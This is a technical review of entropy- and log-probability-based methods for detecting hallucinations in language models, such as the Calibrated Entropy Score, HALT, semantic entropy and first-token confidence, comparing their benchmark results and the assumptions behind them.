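The experiment tested six open models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1). The questions came from eight datasets on trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and school mathematics, with 500 questions from each except one mathematics dataset, which had 300. An answer counted as a hallucination if another OpenAI model, given the reference answer, judged it factually incorrect, so arithmetic errors counted too. Villani and colleagues built the reference distribution from the same answers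 they used to test the score.

The table gives the median AUROC over the 80 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Extra answers sampled | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding Regression | 10 | 0.665 |
| CES | 0 | 0.653 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0 | 0.652 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.652 |
| Kernel language entropy (three versions) | 10 | 0.647–0.651 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0 | 0.562 |

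CES barely improves on the average it was meant to replace. Its median advantage within a combination was 0.007, which is statistically significant and somewhat larger than the table suggests. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy have the same AUROC to three decimal places in all 80 combinations. They are different quantities and should rank at least some answers differently, so the two rows probably report the same score.

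A median of 0.65 means that in about one in three pairs of a correct and a hallucinated answer, the correct one looks more suspicious. Results also varied widely. CES reached 0.79 for Llama 3 8B on arithmetic word problems but only 0.50, no better than guessing, for Llama 2 7B on questions people typed into Google.

CES compares more favourably with multi-sample methods, which sample ten more answers to each question and measure how much they differ, often with the help of another model. Kernel language entropy, for example, refines semantic entropy by scoring how similar the answers are in meaning. Of 17 methods, the best had an average rank of 6.16 and CES had 6.29, a difference easily explained by chance. Sampling ten extra answers therefore improved accuracy little or not at all here, even compared with plain length-normalised entropy.

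P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. This takes a second pass but doesn't require generating more answers. P(True) beat CES in only 4 of the 48 combinations with small open models, but in 21 of the 32 with OpenAI models. For GPT-4o mini on biomedical questions, P(True) scored 0.85 and CES scored 0.70. The second pass may be worth the extra computation with a more capable model.

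### The shape of the entropy distribution

Villani and colleagues call the entropy distribution a "fingerprint" because of a separate test. For each combination, they pooled the token entropies from correct answers and those from hallucinated answers, and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The median gap was 0.10, and the gap was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 combinations. After they subtracted each group's mean, the gap was significant in all 80. They conclude that the shape of the distribution carries information beyond the mean.

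Oddly, removing one difference between the groups makes more of the results significant. This is probably because models are nearly certain of many tokens, so both groups have a large cluster of entropies close to zero, and subtracting different means moves the two clusters apart.

Suppose 60% of the tokens in both correct and hallucinated answers have zero entropy. The rest are spread evenly between 0 and 2 nats in correct answers, and between 0 and 2.4 nats in hallucinated ones. The mean entropies are then 0.40 and 0.48 nats, and the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.07. Subtracting each group's mean moves the zero-entropy tokens to −0.40 in correct answers and −0.48 in hallucinated ones, which increases the largest gap to about 0.6.

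The shapes differ in this example, but the test greatly exaggerates the difference. Entropies can't fall below zero, and when many are close to it, a higher mean nearly always comes with a different shape. The AUROC comparison tests more directly whether shape helps detect hallucinations, and the gain was small.

### The guarantee and its assumption

CES comes with a mathematical guarantee that the two older scores lack. Let μ₀ be the mean token entropy in correct answers and d the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the detector flags answers with a CES above √F(μ), for some μ greater than μ₀, then

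false alarm rate ≤ exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)²)

A similar bound applies to the probability of missing a hallucination, so both kinds of error become exponentially less likely as answers get longer. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that the average of independent values is far from its expected value.

For short answers, the bound is too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a μ 0.5 nats above μ₀, it guarantees only that the false alarm rate for a ten-token answer is below 96%. An answer would need 829 tokens to bring the bound down to 5%. If entropy is computed from just the top 20 candidates, ln d becomes ln 20 and 54 tokens are enough. The median answer in the experiment had between 4 and 15 tokens, depending on the dataset.

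The guarantee also assumes that the token entropies in correct answers are independent draws from one distribution. Real text breaks this assumption. For example, the first token of a name often determines the next, so a low-entropy token tends to follow a high-entropy one. A hard question can also raise the entropy throughout an answer.

To check whether token entropies are independent, Villani and colleagues measured the correlation between each token's entropy and the next token's within each answer. The median correlation was only 0.06, and 80.5% of answers fell within the range expected of independent values. But that range is so wide for short answers (±0.98 for four tokens and ±0.51 for 15) that few of them could have fallen outside it.

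This kind of correlation also leaves out differences between answers, because it measures each token's entropy relative to the answer's own mean. If a hard question raises every entropy in a correct answer, the mean stays high however long the answer is, so more tokens don't reduce the false alarm rate as the formula implies.

Villani and colleagues confirmed the predicted decline in errors, but on synthetic data. They drew entropies at random from the pools, so the entropies were independent. Error rates fell from 30% to 40% at about ten tokens to below 0.1% at 1,000. They did not test long answers written by a model.

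### Calibration labels and transfer

Estimating the reference distribution can require many labels. Under the same assumption, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) correct answers are enough to estimate F to within ε everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738. At the experiment's median hallucination rate of 27%, someone would have to judge about 1,000 answers to find that many correct ones.

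The labels made almost no difference to AUROC. The unsupervised version also had a median of 0.653, and so did the supervised one after Villani and colleagues flipped half the labels at random. This is because F never decreases, so an answer with both a higher mean and a higher maximum than another can't score lower, whatever the reference distribution. The distribution only affects how the mean and maximum trade off when one answer has the higher mean and the other has the higher maximum. Choosing a threshold and finding out how many flagged answers are wrong still require labels.

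Villani and colleagues' results don't show whether a threshold chosen for one model or dataset works for another, because they built a separate reference distribution for each of the 80 combinations and AUROC compares answers only within a combination. They describe the scores as comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold, which, if true, would support the fifth assumption, that one threshold serves everywhere.

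### Detectors that learn from log-probabilities

Detectors trained on labelled answers provide better evidence on transfer. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats an answer as a time series. At each position, it takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and the 19 most likely alternatives, and adds five summary values, including the entropy of these 20 candidates. A small neural network with five million parameters processes the sequence in both directions and outputs a probability of hallucination.

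HALT was trained on about 60,000 labelled responses and tested on ten categories of task, six of them absent from the training data. Depending on the category, a hallucination was an unsupported or false statement, an invalid reasoning step or a wrong final answer. The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a detector's performance on hallucinated and correct responses. HALT scored 0.67, while the best detector trained only on summaries of the whole response scored 0.43. This is much stronger evidence than the CES results that averaging discards useful information.

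With one threshold for all ten categories, average entropy scored 0.33, the same as a detector that gives every response the same label. That counts against the fifth assumption, but the entropies measure Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty in predicting the responses, not the uncertainty of the models that wrote them. Shapiro and colleagues ran text from many sources through Llama to get comparable probabilities.

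Shapiro and colleagues also tested HALT on answers that Llama wrote itself. HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on reading comprehension questions from SQuAD, 0.65 on conversational questions from CoQA and 0.59 on news summaries. SelfCheckGPT, which samples 20 more answers and checks them for contradictions, did worse on SQuAD (0.65) but better on CoQA (0.91) and the news summaries (0.68), according to figures they took from another team.

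HALT transfers poorly between models. When Shapiro and colleagues tested the detector trained on Llama's log-probabilities with those from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The score of the detector trained on Qwen fell from 0.63 to 0.51 when tested on Llama, about what random guessing would achieve. Training a new detector takes less than half an hour on one GPU, but labeling the new model's answers would take far more work. Even the detector trained for Qwen scored only 0.33 on algorithmic reasoning, where the Llama detector had scored 0.77.

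A simpler method needs fewer labels. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) start with the entropy production rate, which is length-normalised entropy computed from the top candidates (15 in their main tests). Their learned version separates the contributions to entropy by rank. The candidate of rank k, with probability pₖ, contributes −pₖ log₂ pₖ. The detector takes each rank's mean and maximum contribution over the answer, and logistic regression assigns the weights. With 15 ranks, there are only 31 parameters to learn.

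Moslonka and colleagues trained it on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on a second dataset, WebQuestions, without retraining. Another language model labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333 answers. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four open models with 8 billion to 24 billion parameters.

| Method | Extra answers sampled | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
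|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy production rate | 0 | 0.746–0.814 | 0.625–0.682 |
| Learned version | 0 | 0.820–0.858 | 0.648–0.732 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 10 | 0.701–0.811 | 0.593–0.662 |

The learned weights helped on both datasets and for every model, so they carried over to new questions. The unweighted entropy also did worse on WebQuestions, which suggests that the signal itself is weaker there. Computing either entropy score takes about 80 microseconds, while SelfCheckGPT takes at least ten seconds.

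### Entropy from a short list

Exact entropy requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but a commercial interface typically returns 20 at most. Let Q be the total probability of the tokens missing from the list and n their number. The missing entropy is greatest when these tokens are all equally likely, so

missing entropy ≤ Q log₂(n/Q)

Moslonka and colleagues measured Q on 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. With ten candidates listed, the median Q was below 0.0001. Their setup never sampled beyond the top 50 candidates, so the entropy at a typical position was missing at most 0.002 bits.

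The loss can be much larger where the model is uncertain. If 5% of the probability is missing and could be anywhere in a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the calculated entropy can be up to 1.06 bits too low. Rescaling the listed probabilities so that they add up to one, as HALT does, can lower it further. The earlier long-tailed distribution has a 20% chance of an unlikely token. Keeping only the top 20 tokens cut its entropy from 2.72 bits to 0.30, and rescaling reduces it to 0.06, which makes the model look almost certain.

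Even so, short lists of log-probabilities seem to be enough for ranking answers. HALT's macro-F1 rose from 0.59 with one log-probability per position to 0.66 with ten and 0.67 with 20. Moslonka and colleagues' learned detector stopped improving at about eight to ten. But a threshold set on full entropy won't necessarily work for entropy calculated from a short list.

### Access to log-probabilities

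Anyone who runs an open model can compute all of these scores, but access to log-probabilities from commercial models has become patchy. Google added them to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returns them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Another user reports that requests for log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro worked at first, then failed with an error that the models did not support the feature (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*).

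Access to log-probabilities from OpenAI's models depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page warns that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, on OpenAI's developer forum, no reasoning model had returned log-probabilities since o1-preview, the company's first. Later models can return them with reasoning switched off. A user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got them from both models this way, but not when the output had to follow a fixed data format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a test with reasoning off returned the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

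These reports predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and the companies can change access at any time. Switching off reasoning also changes the answers, so a score obtained that way doesn't apply to what the model would write after reasoning.

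## Where in an answer the signal appears

Whole-answer scores such as the Calibrated Entropy Score do not account for where in an answer the entropy is high. But position matters for a program that reacts while the model is still writing, because it relies on the fourth assumption, that the signal appears at or before the false word.

### The first token of a false passage

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data that six language models wrote from source texts. Annotators marked every span (a run of consecutive tokens) that contradicted the source or had no support in it, so a span counted as "false" can still be true of the world. Snel and Oh recomputed the logits for every token in the responses of the four open models, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama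 2. Their data had 6,857 false spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens depending on the model.

They grouped the false tokens by position within the span and compared each group with the tokens outside the spans. At the first token of a span, entropy separated false from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 for all four models. From the second token on, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. Other measures computed from the logits were also not reliable at every position.

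The first-token result varied widely between responses. Some of this variation is noise, because responses with false spans averaged only about two each. But some false spans must begin without a rise in entropy, or the overall AUROC would be higher.

The 0.8 figure may also partly reflect the kind of word that begins a false span. Snel and Oh's comparison group includes word endings, commas and words like "of", many of which have almost no entropy. A false span often begins at a name or a number, where entropy tends to be high even if the name is right. Snel and Oh checked that correct text shows no similar pattern, but they grouped its tokens by position in the response, so they didn't compare the first token of a false name with the first token of a true one, which is a harder test.

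### Confidence after an error

The signal fades quickly in an invented name because the first token makes the rest easier to predict. Suppose someone asks a model who designed a bridge it has no information about, and it answers "Halvorsen" in three tokens: "Hal", "vor" and "sen". Before the first token, 32 beginnings of surnames are equally likely, so the entropy is 5 bits. After "Hal", "vor" has a probability of 0.95, and "sen" then has a probability of 0.99. If each has only one alternative, the entropy is 0.29 bits for "vor" and 0.08 bits for "sen".

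All three tokens belong to the same wrong name, but only the first has high entropy. The distribution at "Hal" reflects the model's lack of information about the bridge. The distributions at "vor" and "sen" are conditioned on the incorrect "Hal", so they reflect how surnames with that beginning usually continue, which the model has learned well.

*Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) puts this formally. The model supplies the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the paper interprets this as the probability that the token is true if the previous one was. Writing Tᵢ for the event that token i is true, the law of total probability gives

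P(Tᵢ) = P(Tᵢ | Tᵢ₋₁) P(Tᵢ₋₁) + P(Tᵢ | not Tᵢ₋₁) (1 − P(Tᵢ₋₁))

In the bridge example, "Hal" has a 1 in 32 chance of being correct. If the rest of a name can't be correct when its start is wrong, the second term is zero, and the probability that "vor" is correct is 0.95 × 0.03, or about 0.03. The model gives that token a probability of 0.95. Ordinary generation doesn't provide the other terms in the formula, so the paper's method learns to estimate how much each step depends on the one before. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token.

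Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) give an extreme example in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They paired a request for an explanation about Obama with the answer "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" and measured the probability that Llama 3 8B gave each token. The probability was near zero up to "Harry Potter" and close to its maximum from "Philosopher" on, because the rest of the title fits the words before it. Averaging over the whole answer would make the model look fairly confident in this nonsensical answer, and a longer title would make it look more confident still. Seo and colleagues also found that, on short factual questions, average confidence correlated less with correctness as they included more tokens.

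The same effect could explain some poor results for entropy on long text. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) computed entropy on RAGTruth with a small stand-in model, TinyLlama, and got an AUROC of only 0.551 over all tokens. Itkin attributes the low score to the stand-in. But a false token in RAGTruth is followed by another 90% of the time, so the average false span is about ten tokens long. If the AUROC is 0.8 at the first token and 0.52 at each of the other nine, the average is 0.55. Even entropy from the model that wrote the text could therefore score this badly when most false tokens come after the first in their span.

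Confidence may not recover as completely between larger units of text. *LoRU* (2026) measured the mean surprisal of reasoning steps in 100 responses from Qwen3.6-27B. Across 839 pairs of neighbouring steps, a step tended to have higher surprisal if the one before it did. But a shift in uncertainty at the second step is poor evidence that the first was wrong. When the researchers controlled what the first step contained, the uncertainty of the second shifted after both correct and incorrect content, with no reliable difference between correct answers and the wrong answers furthest from them.

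### The first token of a short answer

If most of the information is in the first token, a single entropy value might be enough for a short answer. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested this on 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave one greedy answer per question from memory, and a larger Qwen model judged whether it matched the reference answer.

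Their score uses the 100 most probable candidates for the first content-bearing token, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. With H in nats,

first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

The result is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. The interest-rate example, with an entropy of 0.90 nats, would score about 0.8.

For comparison, Gabriel and Wang sampled ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and measured the share that agreed with the greedy answer. They counted agreement in meaning, which a separate model judged, and agreement in wording. They also prompted each model to give its confidence as a number. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three models.

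| Method | Extra answers sampled | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0 | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning | 10 | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in full wording | 10 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in first word | 10 | 0.802 | 0.703 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 0 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence had the highest AUROC in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but it beat agreement in meaning by a statistically significant margin in only three. Gabriel and Wang conclude that first-token confidence matches repeated sampling with about an eleventh of the generation compute. Adding agreement in meaning to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so the two scores carry much of the same information.

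Short answers suit the method because the first token usually determines which answer the model gives. If a model asked who wrote *Hamlet* begins with "William", it will probably continue with "Shakespeare". Sampled answers that differ tend to differ from the first token on, so ten samples give a rough estimate of a distribution that the model has already computed exactly. Agreement in first word measures almost the same choice but relies on ten samples, and its weak result supports this explanation. Ten samples also allow only eleven possible scores, so many answers tie, which alone could account for part of the gap.

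The method can still fail on short answers. If a model splits its probability between John Adams and John Quincy Adams, the first token looks certain because both answers begin with "John". Conversely, the first token can look uncertain when the probability is split between "Leonardo" and "da", even though both can begin the same correct answer. Gabriel and Wang point out that a confident error also gets a high score. They didn't compare their score with the probability of the whole answer or with P(True), so the first token may not be the best of the signals that take little compute, even for these questions.

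### Answers that open with filler

Gabriel and Wang told the models to answer in as few words as possible. Their rule for finding the first content-bearing token skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", but not ordinary words. If a model starts with "The author of *Hamlet* is", the rule picks "The", where the entropy has little to do with who wrote the play.

Seo and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to explain 2,152 subjects and used the average probability of the top candidates at the first token to predict whether each explanation would be wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. About 85% of the responses began by repeating the subject, such as "Breaking Dawn", which a model can do confidently whether or not it knows anything about the book.

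Telling the model to answer in one word raised the AUROC to 0.63. Only 12% of responses then began with part of the subject's name. For *Breaking Dawn*, the top candidate was "Tw", the start of "Twilight", the name of its series, so the answer depended on some knowledge of the book. The same instruction raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.57 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and from 0.65 to 0.72 for the smaller version on Mintaka, a set of short factual questions. These scores are modest, and using them for long answers has a further problem, because a model may give "Twilight" a high probability and still invent the plot of *Breaking Dawn*.

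### False alarms in biographies

A long answer contains many names and dates, each with its own first token. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether token-level scores can pick out the false ones. Its dataset, HalluEntity, was built from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. An earlier project had split the biographies into short factual claims and labeled them using Wikipedia. GPT-4o matched these claims to words and phrases in the text, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is correct and the place is false.

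This produced 18,785 labelled units, of which 15% were false. Yeh and colleagues call them entities, but they include neutral words such as "he" and "on", which always count as correct. Seventeen open models with at least 2.7 billion parameters then supplied the probabilities for ChatGPT's text, so the scores, as with HALT, reflect the uncertainty of those models rather than ChatGPT's own. Each entity's score is the average over its tokens, which can hide high uncertainty at the first token. "Halvorsen" would score 1.79 bits, even though its first token, "Hal", scores 5 bits.

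The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B at the threshold that gave each score its best F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged entities that are false) and recall (the share of false entities that are flagged). The last column follows from precision, recall and the 15% error rate.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Share of all entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.568 | 0.180 | 0.742 | 62% |
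| Entropy | 0.571 | 0.166 | 0.860 | 78% |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 0.565 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance | 0.672 | 0.261 | 0.505 | 29% |
| Focus | 0.784 | 0.384 | 0.658 | 26% |

Entropy flagged more than three-quarters of the text to catch 86% of the errors. Its precision was barely higher than the 15% that flagging everything would give. Entropy did no better with a larger model, with an AUROC of 0.571 for Llama 3 8B and 0.567 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The best result, 0.656, came from phi-2, the smallest of the 17 models. Every score did badly on biographies with few errors, with an F1 of around 0.2.

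Many of the false alarms were on names, such as "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale*, which got high uncertainty scores even where they were correct. Names are wrong more often than other words, but most are right, and a model that can't predict a name from the preceding text will be uncertain about it whether or not it is correct. The RAGTruth study didn't compare false names with true ones, and these false alarms suggest that 0.8 is too optimistic for telling them apart.

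Words near the start of a sentence also caused false alarms. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were false, compared with 25% in the middle and 36% of the last six. But surprisal was high at the start, where a sentence can continue in many ways, and fell towards the end as the earlier words narrowed the options. In one example, surprisal was higher for "Fernandinho began" than for "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" later in the sentence.

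### Scores that use context

The last three scores in the table adjust the token probabilities in different ways. Claim-Conditioned Probability uses a second model to check whether the alternatives to a token would change the meaning, but at its best threshold it flagged everything. Shifting Attention to Relevance multiplies a token's surprisal by how much the sentence's meaning changes when the token is removed. The method cut false alarms but missed about half of the errors. Removing "Santa" from "Santa Cruz" barely changes the measured meaning of a sentence, so the method gives little weight to a name that may be wrong.

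Focus deals directly with confidence that depends on an earlier mistake. It gives a score of zero to every token that isn't part of a keyword, such as a name, a noun or a number. For the others,

scoreᵢ = hᵢ + 0.9 Σⱼ aᵢⱼ scoreⱼ

where hᵢ combines the token's own surprisal and entropy, after an adjustment for how rare each word is, and aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that goes to the earlier token j. Suppose "Hal" has a score of 10 and "vor" has an h of only 0.3. If half of the attention from "vor" goes to "Hal" and the rest goes to tokens with a score of zero, then "vor" scores 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10, or 4.8. The doubt about the first token carries over to the second.

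This reduced the number of missed errors late in sentences, where surprisal did worst. But it also increased false alarms there, because a model can attend to an uncertain word while writing a true phrase that doesn't depend on it. For example, if the model is unsure of a footballer's birthplace, attention to that word can raise the score given to the name of the player's club, even though the club is correct.

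Focus had the highest AUROC for all 17 models, between 0.74 and 0.79, but carrying uncertainty forward from earlier words explains only part of this result. Neutral words always count as correct in this dataset, so any score that ignores them has an advantage. About 31% of proper nouns were false, so flagging all of them would give a precision of about 0.31, not far below Focus's 0.38.

### Reacting while the model writes

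A program that intervenes during generation has less information than these detectors. Itkin's detector combined TinyLlama's probabilities with 27 other features, such as whether a word appears in the source. On RAGTruth, it reached an AUROC of 0.840 when it processed the response in both directions, but 0.802 when it used only the text so far. A version that judged each token separately with a linear rule scored 0.730.

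False spans are rare, which makes detection harder still. In RAGTruth, only about 0.6% of correct tokens come just before the start of a false span. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 might catch 70% of first false tokens while flagging 25% of correct ones. Among 1,000 tokens where a false span could begin, about six would begin one. The detector would catch about four of those and raise about 250 false alarms. Alarms this frequent are tolerable only if responding to them takes little compute and does no harm to correct text.

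A program could instead wait for more evidence. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies the statistics of change detection, which factories use to notice when a machine starts producing defective parts. For a detector that runs for an average of γ correct tokens before a false alarm,

minimum average delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the average evidence, in nats, that each false token provides. Itkin estimated D at about 3.5 nats for the combined features. With γ set to 100, the minimum is 4.6/3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

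Real detectors were much slower. Itkin tested several on 2,700 RAGTruth responses, 943 of which contained a false span. With γ at 100, the fastest detector caught only 24% of the errors and took 11.5 tokens on average to react to those. The one with the best recall caught 40% and took 17.9 tokens. Both delays are longer than the median false span, so the span has often ended by the time the detector flags it.

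The false alarm rate in this test isn't low either. Responses averaged about 120 tokens, so a detector with one false alarm per 100 correct tokens would interrupt a typical correct response about once. A stricter limit on false alarms would make detection slower. Itkin also sampled five more responses and added their disagreement as another feature, but this did not make detection noticeably faster.

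Waiting therefore delays the warning without making it reliable. The entropix sampler instead uses the entropy before choosing each token. In the bridge example, its only clear warning would come before "Hal". If the sampler picks "Hal" anyway, the entropy at the next token is 0.29 bits, so a rule based only on the current entropy would treat "vor" as an easy choice and complete the wrong name.

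## Separating uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts

A rule that reacts to high entropy also reacts wherever several words fit equally well. In two sentences about lakes from Ahdritz and colleagues, the model gives both "Finland" and "lakes" a probability of 5%, but only its uncertainty about "Finland" is uncertainty about a fact.

### How the entropy of an answer splits

Suppose a model is certain that Paris is the capital of France but is equally likely to answer "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" or "France's capital is Paris". These answers begin with four different tokens, so the first token has an entropy of 2 bits. If the model is instead uncertain about the capital and equally likely to answer "Paris", "Rome", "London" or "Madrid", the first token also has an entropy of 2 bits.

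The chain rule of entropy separates the two cases. Let S be the exact wording of an answer and C its meaning. The wording settles the meaning, so knowing C as well as S adds no entropy, and the chain rule gives

H(S) = H(C) + H(S | C)

H(C) is the entropy of the meaning. H(S | C) is the average entropy of the wording within each meaning, weighted by the meaning's probability. When all the model's possible answers mean Paris, H(C) is zero and H(S | C) is 2 bits. When each possible answer has a different meaning, H(C) is 2 bits and H(S | C) is zero.

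Applying the chain rule one token at a time shows that H(S) also equals the sum of the token entropies along an answer, averaged over all the answers the model could give. Scores that add up or average token entropies therefore mix the two terms.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits if all three answers are counted separately, and 0.47 bits if the two Paris answers are counted as one. The difference of 0.89 bits, about two-thirds of the total, comes from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

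The split doesn't completely isolate uncertainty about facts, though. "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and "Sweden has beautiful cities" mean different things, so the choice between them adds to H(C) even though both are true. A question with one right answer leaves little choice about what to say, so methods that estimate H(C) are easiest to apply to factual questions.

### Calculating semantic entropy

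Semantic entropy estimates H(C). Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and their research group at the University of Oxford, OATML, published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024.

The method starts by sampling several answers to the same question, usually ten. A second model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other. It makes this comparison in the context of the question. "Paris" states nothing on its own, but as a reply to a question about the capital of France it means the same as the full sentence. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and calculates

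SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

where the sum runs over the groups c. OATML uses each answer's average log-probability per token here, so that long answers don't count for less. There is also a discrete version for models that don't reveal token probabilities, in which P(c) is simply the share of the sampled answers in group c. It performed about as well.

In one of OATML's examples, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). Suppose that ten sampled answers all use different wording, and that six name G12C, three name G12D and one names another protein. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the discrete semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. Without grouping, ten different answers have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If all ten had named G12C in different words, the entropy without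 grouping would still be 3.32 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

The 2023 version averaged the surprisals of the groups without weighting them by probability. In this example it would give 1.93 bits, because the single stray answer counts as much as the six correct ones together. OATML found that weighting the groups gave much better results.

Ten samples still give only a rough estimate of semantic entropy. If a model puts 80% of its probability on one meaning, all ten answers will share that meaning about 11% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero.

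The grouping step can also separate answers that agree or merge answers that differ. When OATML asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the exact date and others only the year. The method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. In another case, the question was what encephalitis inflames, and the method treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although only one was right. Such mistakes seem to be fairly rare on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it accurate in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

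### What grouping by meaning adds

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four open models from the OPT family, with 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L) was above 0.3. Semantic entropy predicted whether the largest model's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings, without using any probabilities, gave an AUROC of 0.79.

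In its broader 2024 study, OATML tested six models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, questions typed into Google, and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in full sentences without any supporting passage. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True).

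Both entropy scores use the same ten samples, so the gap of about 0.10 is a fair measure of what grouping adds when answers are full sentences. But the weaker score is the entropy of whole sampled answers, so the comparison doesn't show that semantic entropy beats token entropy from a single pass, which takes less compute.

OATML limits its claim to confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The AUROC of 0.790 covers wrong answers of every kind, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations.

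In longer texts, samples can again differ in content as well as wording. If a program resamples a sentence in a biography, one version may describe the person's family and the next their profession, and both may be correct. OATML therefore splits the text into single claims and has a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the method averages the semantic entropy over a claim's questions. In OATML's test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The method is reasonable, but it needs a finished text and several extra answers per claim, so a sampler could hardly use it while generating text.

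Even a single question takes considerable computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the second model would have to check each pair in both directions, but comparing each new answer with just one member of each group usually avoids most of this work. OATML estimates that the whole process takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, even with only about five samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) replaces the simple estimate with a Bayesian one and reaches the same performance with 41% fewer sampled answers on average.

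### Later comparisons with token scores

Studies since 2024 mostly agree that semantic entropy works, but its advantage over scores that take less computation is often small. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) judged correctness with GPT-4o mini instead of ROUGE-L, the overlap rule that Kuhn and colleagues used, and this greatly changed the results of many detectors. For Mistral 7B on questions typed into Google, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for perplexity and from 0.84 to 0.73 for semantic entropy.

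The table shows the mean AUROC over three question-answering datasets with the new judge and with five example answers in each prompt.

| Score | Extra answers sampled | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |

Semantic entropy was the most consistent of the methods tested, which helps anyone who can't check a detector on each new model. But perplexity did slightly better on Llama, and on Mistral answer length was almost as informative as semantic entropy.

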